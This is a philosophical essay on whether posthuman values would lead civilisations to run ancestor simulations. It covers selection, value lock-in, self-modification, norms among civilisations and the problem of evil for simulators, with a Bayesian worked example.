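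### Pearce's reply to the sceptic

Pearce admits that he can't be sure the sceptic is wrong. But he points out that early twenty-first-century humans came up with the idea of ancestor simulations, and a few of them like it because it seems the kind of thing they would do with better computers. If we know nothing about posthuman motives, the idea's appeal to humans is no evidence that posthumans would act on it. Running ancestor simulations is then one of an immense number of things posthumans might do, and Pearce thinks its probability might seem "vanishingly small".

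Someone who claims that posthumans are unfathomable has little basis for also claiming that they would probably simulate us. But this doesn't show that the probability is small, because the figure depends on how we divide up the options. Ancestor simulations get one chance in a million if we list a million activities and treat them all as equally likely, but one chance in two if we list only "runs ancestor simulations" and "doesn't". Someone who knows nothing about posthumans has no reason to prefer either list.

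The options don't exclude each other either, because a civilisation can do many things at once. If each of a million posthumans picked one of a million possible projects at random, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them picked ancestor simulations. So a long list of options can make it unlikely that any particular posthuman will simulate us without making it unlikely that somebody will.

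The problem gets worse if there are many civilisations. In the earlier worked example, simulated people were a minority only if fewer than one posthuman civilisation in 100 million was interested in running ancestor simulations. Pearce could avoid this problem if all civilisations chose alike, but someone who knows nothing about their motives has no reason to think they would.

We may be able to predict some of the methods posthumans would use without knowing their goals. A reasoning beetle might never work out why people build cathedrals, but it could correctly guess that they need food. Similarly, civilisations with very different goals might simulate others for the same reason as a paperclip maximiser, to predict how rivals will behave.

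Pearce's reply also relies on a claim about posthuman motives. He considers ancestor simulations even less likely because so much of evolved life is squalid, but this would deter posthumans only if they disliked squalor. Our ignorance of their motives also undercuts his hope that their benevolence will extend to all sentient beings. He could present the two arguments as alternatives, so that either we know enough about posthumans to expect kindness or we know too little to expect simulations. But in the second case, we also know too little to expect that they won't run them.

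### Four processes that could shape values

We probably aren't that ignorant. Some processes could change or preserve a civilisation's values whether or not its members had any insight into ethics.

| Process | What goes in | What values come out | What would break the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Varied minds that copy themselves and compete | Those that help their holders spread | An authority that controls reproduction |
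| Lock-in | The values of whoever holds power early on | The same values, for a very long time | Strong rivals, or founders who leave questions open |
| Self-modification | What people wish they wanted | Motives their earlier selves approved of | Side effects, or people with conflicting wishes |
| Norms among civilisations | Each one's aims, power and expectations of the others | Rules that most would rather keep than break | Distance, secrecy or very unequal power |

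### Selection

Values that lead their holders to make more copies of themselves become more common, whether or not anyone admires them. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) applies this to uploads, which are human minds transferred to computers. An upload could rent an arithmetic program instead of keeping its own ability to add, then rent language skills, and eventually rent a program to make its decisions. Uploads that preferred to do everything themselves would be less efficient, and rivals would displace them. The result could be a rich, clever society in which nobody is conscious. In another scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except drudgery, because friendship and play no longer help anyone compete.

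Bostrom describes these two outcomes to undermine the assumption that evolution leads somewhere good, not to predict that either will happen. But if evolution did go wrong, it could do so quickly, since he suggests that a population of uploads might double within days. Suppose one upload in a million has a trait that gives it 1% more copies per generation. Uploads with the trait would make up half the population after about 1,400 generations, which is less than eight years if a generation lasts two days.

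In *On Evolved Values* (2021), the economist Robin Hanson expects selection to replace humans' jumble of desires with one explicit goal, to have more descendants. Those desires led our ancestors to have children but often no longer do. (Bostrom observes that a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate to sperm banks, which few men care to do.) A mind that explicitly wanted descendants could work out how to have them in unfamiliar surroundings. Hanson thinks the prediction holds under almost any political system. Under a dictator, for example, selection would favour people who pleased the dictator in order to have more descendants.

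Organisations could evolve in a similar way. *Long Views Are Coming* considers investment funds that are free to reinvest everything they earn. The funds that grew fastest would come to own the most, even if living people disagreed with their aims.

A posthuman who cared only about having descendants would have no sentimental reason to simulate the eighteenth century, and doing so on a large scale would waste resources. A planet-sized computer that simulated a billion histories every year could spend up to about a two-thousandth of its time on them, and rivals that ran none could slowly gain an advantage. But a handful of histories would take almost no computing time, so competition could hardly eliminate ancestor simulations altogether.

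Some wasteful displays persist because only the strong or wealthy can sustain them. A weak peacock can't grow an extravagant tail, and Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for prestige by destroying huge amounts of property. Bostrom doubts that posthumans would need to show off like this, since an auditor could inspect their wealth directly. An ancestor simulation would also make a poor display, because it would use so little of their resources.

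Selection need not favour selfishness. Anyone who cares about the distant future has a reason to survive and gather resources first, whatever they plan to do with them. A patient opponent of suffering could copy herself and save as much as any egoist, then spend her share on others once the competition was over. Hanson objects that altruists who help everybody, such as by building a bridge, may leave fewer people like themselves. But altruists who wait don't face this disadvantage until they start spending. So we may be able to predict from selection that posthumans will be patient, but not what they will eventually do with their resources.

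Bostrom thinks only a single dominant authority, which he calls a "singleton", could control this kind of evolution. It might tax uploads for renting out their mental functions and subsidise those who kept their hobbies. A local government that tried this would fall behind its competitors. Hanson agrees that stopping evolution would take a government for the whole civilisation, but he thinks such a civilisation might slowly rot, and that the policy would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He also allows that competition might settle into a state where having many descendants happens to serve some other value, though that state could be hard to maintain.

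### Lock-in

Governments change course because rulers die, successors reinterpret old documents and rivals seize power. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do the intellectual work people do, could remove these causes of change. An institution could store a detailed record of its founders' values in many places and correct any copying errors. It could give its work to AI systems that don't die, and compare them with stored originals to check that their values hadn't changed. If it also controlled most of the world's economic and military power, nobody on Earth could overthrow it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

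Holden Karnofsky made lock-in part of his case that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he concedes that his discussion of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked a detailed technical report, though he could point to some informal notes by Riedel.

Lock-in preserves whatever the founders valued. If they banned ancestor simulations, the ban could last even if people later changed their minds. This may be the most plausible way for a civilisation to abstain permanently, because people would have to agree only once. But lock-in would also preserve permission to run the simulations, or a mistaken belief that computers cannot host minds.

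Pearce expects our descendants to become wise as they enlarge their minds over generations, but lock-in may happen before then. If it happens soon after the necessary AI exists, the founders will be people much like us, and posthumans will have to live with their decisions. Bostrom points out in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) that people might not recognise the decisive moment. Its effects might not show until long afterwards.

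Lock-in could also make civilisations differ from one another. If each civilisation's values depend on who happened to hold power at one point in its history, nine in ten might permanently ban ancestor simulations and the rest allow them. The share allowing them would still be far larger than one in 100 million.

None of this will happen if rival powers never agree on a common institution, or if the founders deliberately leave moral questions to later generations. Aliens could also destroy the institution. Even perfectly preserved values may not settle new cases. For example, a founder who forbade cruelty to people might never have considered whether a simulated person counts as one.

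### Self-modification

Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects our descendants to rewrite their own genes with the help of AI. He predicts that parents will first screen embryos and later design them. Adults will also edit themselves, including their moods and motivation, and each improvement will make the next one easier. In HedWeb's *Reproductive Revolution*, he calls this "unnatural" selection when parents do it, because they will pick genes for their likely effects on behaviour instead of leaving them to chance.

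The outcome depends on what people want when they begin. Pearce asks what parent would want a depressed, low-status child, and imagines parents choosing children who are clever, beautiful and saintly. He is probably right that they will choose happiness, since parents want their children to be happy and the children benefit. It is less certain that they will choose saintliness, because a child who grieved for simulated strangers would gain nothing from it, and parents who worried about status might prefer a child who didn't.

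Adults who edit their own motives have to judge each change by their current motives. In a well-known thought experiment, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die. For the same kind of reason, a committed sadist would refuse a pill that made him kind.

Self-editing seems more likely to make a society kinder if its members have mixed feelings, since many people wish they cared more about strangers and probably few wish they cared less. But a person torn between curiosity and conscience can end the conflict by removing either one. A historian who felt uneasy about simulating the First World War could edit out either her interest in the war or her unease.

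Edits could also have unintended effects. Pearce describes mice that learned better after scientists gave them extra copies of a gene, but also became more sensitive to pain. A person who tried the same thing might add another edit to dull the pain, and further edits would create more possible interactions. For all we know, an edit that removed suffering might weaken sympathy too. Pearce says that what we will be leaping into is "currently for the most part unknown", which is hard to reconcile with his confidence about what posthumans would find inconceivable.

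He argues that leaving human nature alone would be more dangerous, because men killed over 100 million people in the twentieth century. That may be a good reason to change human nature, but the first people to change it will start out with it. He also expects them to resist any government that tries to restrict their editing. If everybody could redesign their own motives, some people might become kinder than any human has ever been. Others might make themselves indifferent to suffering, and even a few such people could run an enormous number of simulations.

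### Norms among civilisations

Civilisations with different values might still follow common rules, as countries at war can agree on how to treat prisoners. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for the beings whose preferences count most at the scale of the cosmos. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, simulators or gods. He suggests they may share norms, perhaps because advanced minds develop in similar ways or because civilisations meet and negotiate.

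Civilisations that never meet might coordinate by predicting each other's choices, just as two friends who lose each other in a shop may both go to the entrance. Suppose one civilisation hates ancestor simulations and a distant one hates something the first enjoys. If each believes the other reasons as it does, each may refrain from what the other hates because it expects the other to do the same. This is called evidential cooperation. *What can we say about the cosmic host* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, notes that civilisations have less reason to cooperate in this way the less similar their reasoning is, and no reason if their decisions are unrelated.

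Bostrom doesn't propose a norm against ancestor simulations, and his cosmic host may include civilisations that run them. He also leaves open how much say each member would have. The possibilities he lists include one vote per civilisation and one vote per computer operation. If influence depended on computing power, the civilisations best able to run ancestor simulations would have the most say over whether to ban them.

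Posthuman civilisations might find it easier to agree on how to treat simulated people than on a ban on ancestor simulations. A civilisation that suspected it was simulated would have a selfish reason to support a rule requiring simulators to treat their subjects well. It would have much less reason to support a ban, because it might owe its existence to a simulation. Bostrom mentions that simulators could continue the lives of people who had died in a simulation. A rule based on that idea might permit a simulated plague as long as the victims were given better lives afterwards.

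All of this assumes that advanced civilisations are rational in a way we would recognise, can coordinate, and have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. *What can we say about the cosmic host* questions all three assumptions. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three were true would be about 34%.

The essay also distinguishes norms, which several parties follow because they expect the others to, from rules that a stronger party can impose almost effortlessly. Simulated people cannot retaliate against their simulators, so any norm protecting them would have to depend on pressure from other civilisations. Those civilisations would have trouble checking compliance, because messages between distant stars can take thousands of years. Outsiders might also be able to verify only what happens at the edge of a civilisation's territory, while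 an ancestor simulation could run on a small machine deep inside it.

Some civilisations might not take part in the negotiations, either because they don't care what others do or because they are hiding for fear of attack. Others might shut down for billions of years until the universe cools and computation becomes more efficient. A civilisation that was shut down during the negotiations could restart with vast resources and no commitment to the result.

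A civilisation that wanted to cooperate with others might run simulations to learn whom it could trust. In a 2018 thought experiment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano imagined humans simulating evolution until it produced a society slightly less advanced than our own. We would hand the simulated people control of our world only if they proved cooperative. To find out, we would have to see how they behaved under realistic conditions, which would probably include wars and famines.

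### Whether far-future values are likely to be bad

Pessimists can point out that none of these processes reliably eliminates bad values. Selection rewards success, lock-in preserves whatever people already believe, and self-modification depends on the motives of whoever does the editing. Agreements between civilisations may leave out anyone without bargaining power. Pessimists can also cite humanity's record on farmed animals.

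Another worry is that nobody can observe consciousness from outside, so it may always be possible to deny that some minds feel. But advanced civilisations could run experiments that we can't. They could compare people's reports with every measurable process in their brains, and perhaps temporarily give a person some of the experiences of another species. It would be surprising if they learned nothing from this, even if they never found a complete proof.

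Another worry is that people sincerely value things that contain a great deal of suffering. Many love wild nature, although a large share of wild animals die soon after birth, and they might want to spread it to other planets. Posthumans could feel the same way about human history. But people who love nature mostly want to preserve it where it already exists, and space agencies sterilise some spacecraft to avoid carrying microbes to other worlds. Similarly, people who restore medieval churches don't usually want to recreate the suffering of that period.

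Optimists reply that few people want suffering for its own sake, and that a very rich civilisation would face fewer trade-offs between its own comfort and the welfare of others. This argument is less reassuring if an accurate ancestor simulation has to contain suffering.

Superintelligent advisers might also help people work out what they would value if they were better informed, even if there are no moral facts. But people might ignore the advice if it implied that the interests of soil worms outweighed their own.

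Some pessimism about the future has little to do with suffering. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill puts our chance of surviving this century above roughly 80%, but expects a future less than a tenth as good as the best we could achieve. The future could fall that far short if people saw little value in creating happy lives and left most of the universe empty, which a total utilitarian would consider a colossal waste. But those people would also have one less reason to simulate their ancestors.

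## What our own suffering says about whether we are simulated

We cannot observe posthumans' values, but if we are simulated, posthumans created the world we see. Pearce thinks the suffering in this world is strong evidence that our descendants will never run ancestor simulations, and therefore that we don't live in one.

An observation counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes it less likely. An accurate simulation of history would contain as much suffering as the original, so our suffering counts against our being simulated only if simulators would have refused to run a history like ours or would have run a gentler one.

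Pearce's argument therefore depends less on our suffering than his conclusion implies. If posthumans never run ancestor simulations, we don't live in one, and we can conclude this without considering our own pain.

### The problem of evil for simulators

*The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis* (Facal, 2024) deals more directly with suffering. Facal starts from the old question of why an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God would allow so much pain. His example is the 1755 Lisbon earthquake, which killed around 12,000 people. No human caused it, and it served no obvious purpose. Facal argues that we can ask the same question of anyone who makes a world.

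A simulator who wrote the program could change almost anything in it. The simulator would also know what was happening inside, since a simulation that nobody could read would be useless for research or entertainment. So if we are simulated, somebody knew about the earthquake, could have prevented it and didn't care enough to do so. Facal thinks this is unlikely because of three premises:

1. Only civilisations whose members cooperate can build such simulations.
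2. Cooperative civilisations become benevolent and widen their moral circle, probably far enough to include simulated people who can feel.
3. Benevolent civilisations would probably not inflict widespread suffering on simulated people.

Since our world contains widespread suffering, he concludes that we probably do not live in a simulation.

Facal mostly defends the second premise. Cooperation would break down among people who wished each other harm, so he expects any cooperative species to evolve some concern for cooperative partners. He borrows the psychologist Michael Tomasello's idea that when a growing tribe splits into smaller groups, its members keep treating each other well. He also points to the abolition of slavery, the decline of violence and the spread of women's suffrage.

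Tomasello's idea explains concern for people who used to belong to the same group. Simulated people have never been their simulators' partners, and they have no help to offer or withhold. Humans also cooperate very well in running slaughterhouses, so being good at cooperating does not stop a species from causing suffering. The first premise is doubtful too, because a paperclip maximiser could build simulations without cooperating with anyone.

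### Facal's replies to objections

Simulators might set the starting conditions and then leave the simulation alone, since an experiment would be pointless if they controlled its result. Facal replies that kind simulators would make the simulation stop automatically if the suffering became unbearable. He grants that our world may not have reached that limit, but kind simulators would hardly set it high enough to allow the Black Death.

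Another possibility is that one cruel person is running our world alone. Facal thinks that simulating a universe would take more resources than one person is likely to have. This is his weakest reply, because Bostrom's shortcuts would let one person rerun human history on a tiny fraction of a planet-sized computer. Elsewhere in the paper, Facal accepts such shortcuts when he answers the objection that our universe is too vast to simulate. He also says there that a civilisation might be unable to enforce a ban on simulations, in which case he should expect some people to break it.

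Our suffering might also serve a greater good. For example, the simulators may have learned from us how to prevent a pandemic, and so avoided more misery than they caused. Facal admits he has no definitive answer to this. He suggests the simulators could have used simulated people who felt nothing, but such a simulation might not have been accurate enough.

Facal's general reply is that every such story adds details to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less likely. One story is that perhaps a thousand of our years last one second for the simulators, so they haven't yet had time to switch us off. Facal is right that each story is less likely than the bare claim that we live in a simulation. But that claim is true if any of the stories is true, so we have to add up their probabilities. Some of the details are also plausible, since on Bostrom's figures a planet-sized computer would finish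 simulating all of human history before its operators could react.

Facal says that he cannot calculate how much suffering lowers the probability that we are simulated. He asks instead whether we are more likely to live in a simulation run by cruel people or in no simulation at all. Most people would say no simulation, but they might change their minds if they learned that a few cruel people had each run a billion simulations.

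### Which simulators would remain

Turchin and colleagues agree that most benevolent minds would not run simulations in which children die of cancer. When kind simulators refuse to run such worlds, only indifferent or cruel ones are left to run them, which Turchin and colleagues call counter-selection. Children do die of cancer in our world, so if we are simulated, our simulators are probably indifferent or cruel.

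Turchin and colleagues accept that this makes it less likely that we are simulated at all, but suggest that the probability might fall only from 99.999% to 99.9%. That drop would mean removing about 99% of the simulations, leaving about 1,000 simulated people for every unsimulated person instead of about 100,000. We would still almost certainly be in one of the remaining simulations. The figures are only an example, but they illustrate how Facal could be right about nearly all simulators and still be wrong about ours.

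Our world looks more like the work of an indifferent simulator than a cruel one, because a simulator who wanted suffering could have produced much more of it. Dainton's *Natural evil* describes the virtual hells in Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, where billions of conscious people live in constant torment, and remarks that our world is far from the worst conceivable.

Turchin and colleagues also point out that our simulators need not be our descendants. Aliens could simulate a species unlike themselves, just as human game designers invent dragons. So even if Pearce is right about what our descendants will do, other beings who are indifferent to suffering could be simulating us.

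### A worked example

A calculation with Bayes' theorem shows that Facal and Turchin et al. can both be right. We multiply our credence (degree of belief) in each hypothesis by the chance that we would see what we see if it were true, then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose that before considering suffering, someone has a credence of 0.2 that we are unsimulated, 0.7 that benevolent beings simulate us, and 0.1 that indifferent beings do. For simplicity, assume that a world like ours is certain if we are unsimulated. Its probability is one in a thousand if our simulators are benevolent and one in two if they are indifferent, since indifferent simulators might prefer to simulate something else.

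| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of a world like ours | Product | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsimulated | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.798 |
| Simulated by benevolent beings | 0.7 | 0.001 | 0.0007 | 0.003 |
| Simulated by indifferent beings | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.199 |

The credence that we are simulated falls from 0.8 to about 0.20, as Facal would expect. Nearly all of that 0.20 is credence that our simulators are indifferent, as Turchin and colleagues would expect.

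If we swap the 0.7 and the 0.1, so that most simulators are indifferent, the credence that we are simulated falls only to about 0.64.

With the original numbers, Pearce is right that suffering is strong evidence that we are unsimulated, because a world like ours is about sixteen times as likely if we are unsimulated as if we are simulated. After the swap, it is only about 2.3 times as likely. In both cases, benevolent simulators would barely affect the result, even if they ran a trillion paradises. The result depends on how many simulations indifferent beings run for every unsimulated world.

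One chance in a thousand may be too low for benevolent simulators, who might want to bring back the dead or might have switched off our experience during the worst pain. Turchin and colleagues also mention simulators who, for moral reasons, give everyone an afterlife in another simulation, including people who have only lived in simulations. Dainton imagines a twenty-second-century child whose history lesson is to spend a few hours as an ordinary adult of our time, with no memory of being a child. The child could have a toothache during the lesson even if the teacher was not cruel.

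If the chance of a world like ours under benevolent simulators were one in ten instead, the credence that we are simulated would fall from 0.8 to about 0.38, with more than half of that 0.38 on benevolent simulators. So suffering is weaker evidence against simulation for anyone who thinks benevolent simulators could have good reasons to run our history.

### Counting abstention only once

Kind civilisations might run no simulations, or only pleasant ones. The worked example assumes that they run simulations but hardly ever choose a world like ours. If they run none, we should exclude them before we consider suffering. That leaves 0.2 for being unsimulated and 0.1 for indifferent simulators, which rescale to two-thirds and one-third. Multiplying the one-third by the chance of one in two and rescaling again gives a credence of 0.20 that we are simulated, as before.

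Making both adjustments would be a mistake, because it would rule out the kind simulators twice. Someone might lower their credence that we are simulated from 0.8 to one-third because kind civilisations abstain, but still assume that seven in eight simulators are kind. If they then treated our suffering as further evidence against simulation, their credence would fall to about 0.03, which is far too low.

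The same mistake is easy to make with Bostrom's formula, which counts only people with experiences like ours. Those experiences include suffering, so a civilisation that runs only paradises adds nobody to the count. Someone who assumes that few civilisations are interested in ancestor simulations, because compassionate posthumans would abstain, has already lowered the formula's result and cannot lower it again on the ground that we suffer.

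### Blaming simulators for natural evil

Some philosophers of religion think suffering could be a reason to believe that we *are* simulated. Believers in God often explain murder and war by saying that God gave people free will, but free will doesn't obviously explain earthquakes or cancer. Philosophers call the suffering these cause "natural evil", and they call an explanation of why God allows evil a "theodicy".

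*The Omission Theodicy* (2025) groups simulation theodicies with those that blame natural evil on the sins of the first humans or on fallen angels. All of them attribute natural evil to the free choices of beings other than God. In a simulation theodicy, those beings are the simulators.

Johnson (2011), in *Natural Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, addresses theists who say they don't need to explain natural evil because they know God exists. He argues that their position commits them to the conclusion that our universe was not designed by God and is most likely a computer simulation, which he says they will find "very unpalatable".

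In *The Simulation Hypothesis and the problem of natural evil, part III* (2012), Johnson describes a conflict between three claims: an all-powerful and perfectly good God exists, God designed the laws of nature, and those laws produce natural disasters. Some theists reply that disasters give people a chance to show courage and compassion. Johnson asks us to imagine a villain who causes disasters with a giant laser and offers the same excuse, and says we would lock him up.

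Dainton is more sympathetic to the idea. He compares disease in our world to violence in the *Grand Theft Auto* games, for which the designers are to blame. Elephants have twenty copies of a gene that suppresses tumours, while humans have one, and childhood cancers kill around 80,000 people a year. An all-powerful God could have given us more copies. Simulators could presumably have done so too, but we don't have to assume that they are perfectly good.

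Dainton also suggests that they might build a planet full of living things to see how it develops, because they would not know enough to predict it. Or they might create worlds as art, since they would probably have plenty of spare time. He finds a precedent in Basilides, a second-century Gnostic who placed our world at the bottom of 365 heavens, created by successively lesser beings.

Dainton thinks a convinced theist who has no better explanation of natural evil should be almost certain that we live in a simulation. This is the opposite of Facal's conclusion, and the worked example shows why. A theist may think that God would almost never create a world like ours directly, so the probability of such a world if we are unsimulated might be one in a thousand instead of 1. If the other numbers stay the same, the credence that we are simulated rises from 0.8 to more than 0.99.

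Somebody who doesn't believe in such a God has no reason to make this change and would have to start from a more general estimate, such as the 20% that Johnson (2012) reaches in the first post of his series. He treats five possible futures as equally likely, including one in which ethical objections stop us from creating simulated worlds, so the figure depends on how he divides up the future.

Simulation theodicies also fit badly with ancestor simulations. As Dainton recognises, they require the unsimulated world to contain far less natural evil than ours, because God would otherwise be responsible for the evil there. But if the simulators live in that world, their ancestors did not suffer from all our plagues and cancers, and our history isn't an accurate copy of theirs. The simulators must have added the extra diseases, so they could not claim that historical accuracy required them.

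### What simulated people could know about their simulators

If we are simulated, everything we know about minds, computers and moral progress comes from inside a program that somebody else wrote. Turchin and colleagues discuss Danila Medvedev's objection that people in a simulation can conclude nothing about the reality outside it, including how powerful their simulators' computers are, what their simulators consider ethical, and whether the simulators are related to them. On HedWeb, Pearce similarly doubts that people whose simulators had deceived them could know anything about unsimulated reality, or even find words to describe it.

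Turchin and colleagues reply with an example about dreaming. Suppose you meet an alien who seems to know everything and tells you that you are dreaming. If the alien is real, it is telling the truth. If it isn't real, you must have dreamed it. So you are dreaming either way, even though you cannot trust what you hear in dreams.

Bostrom's three-way conclusion still holds despite the objection, for a similar reason. Either we are simulated and his third alternative is true, or we are not and he can rely on our evidence about computers because it is genuine.

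Facal cannot defend his argument in the same way. If we are unsimulated, our record of moral progress is real, and we may learn something about other civilisations from it. But if we are simulated, his conclusion is false, however much progress our history contains. An indifferent simulator could easily run a world whose people abolish slavery, whereas a kind one would probably have left slavery out. So we cannot infer from humans' moral progress that our simulators are kind.

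The problem is less serious for ancestor simulations. If we lived in an accurate one, our history would match the simulators' past, and we could learn from it how their ancestors evolved and what they once believed. But our evidence would stop at the present, and Pearce expects the important moral changes to come later. If the simulators were aliens or had invented our history for a game, we couldn't assume that their past resembled ours.

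Pearce claims that agony is disturbing by nature. If he is right, a person in agony could know this from their own pain, whether or not they were simulated, and agony would disturb any simulator who felt it. But the person could not tell from their pain whether their simulators had ever felt anything like it.
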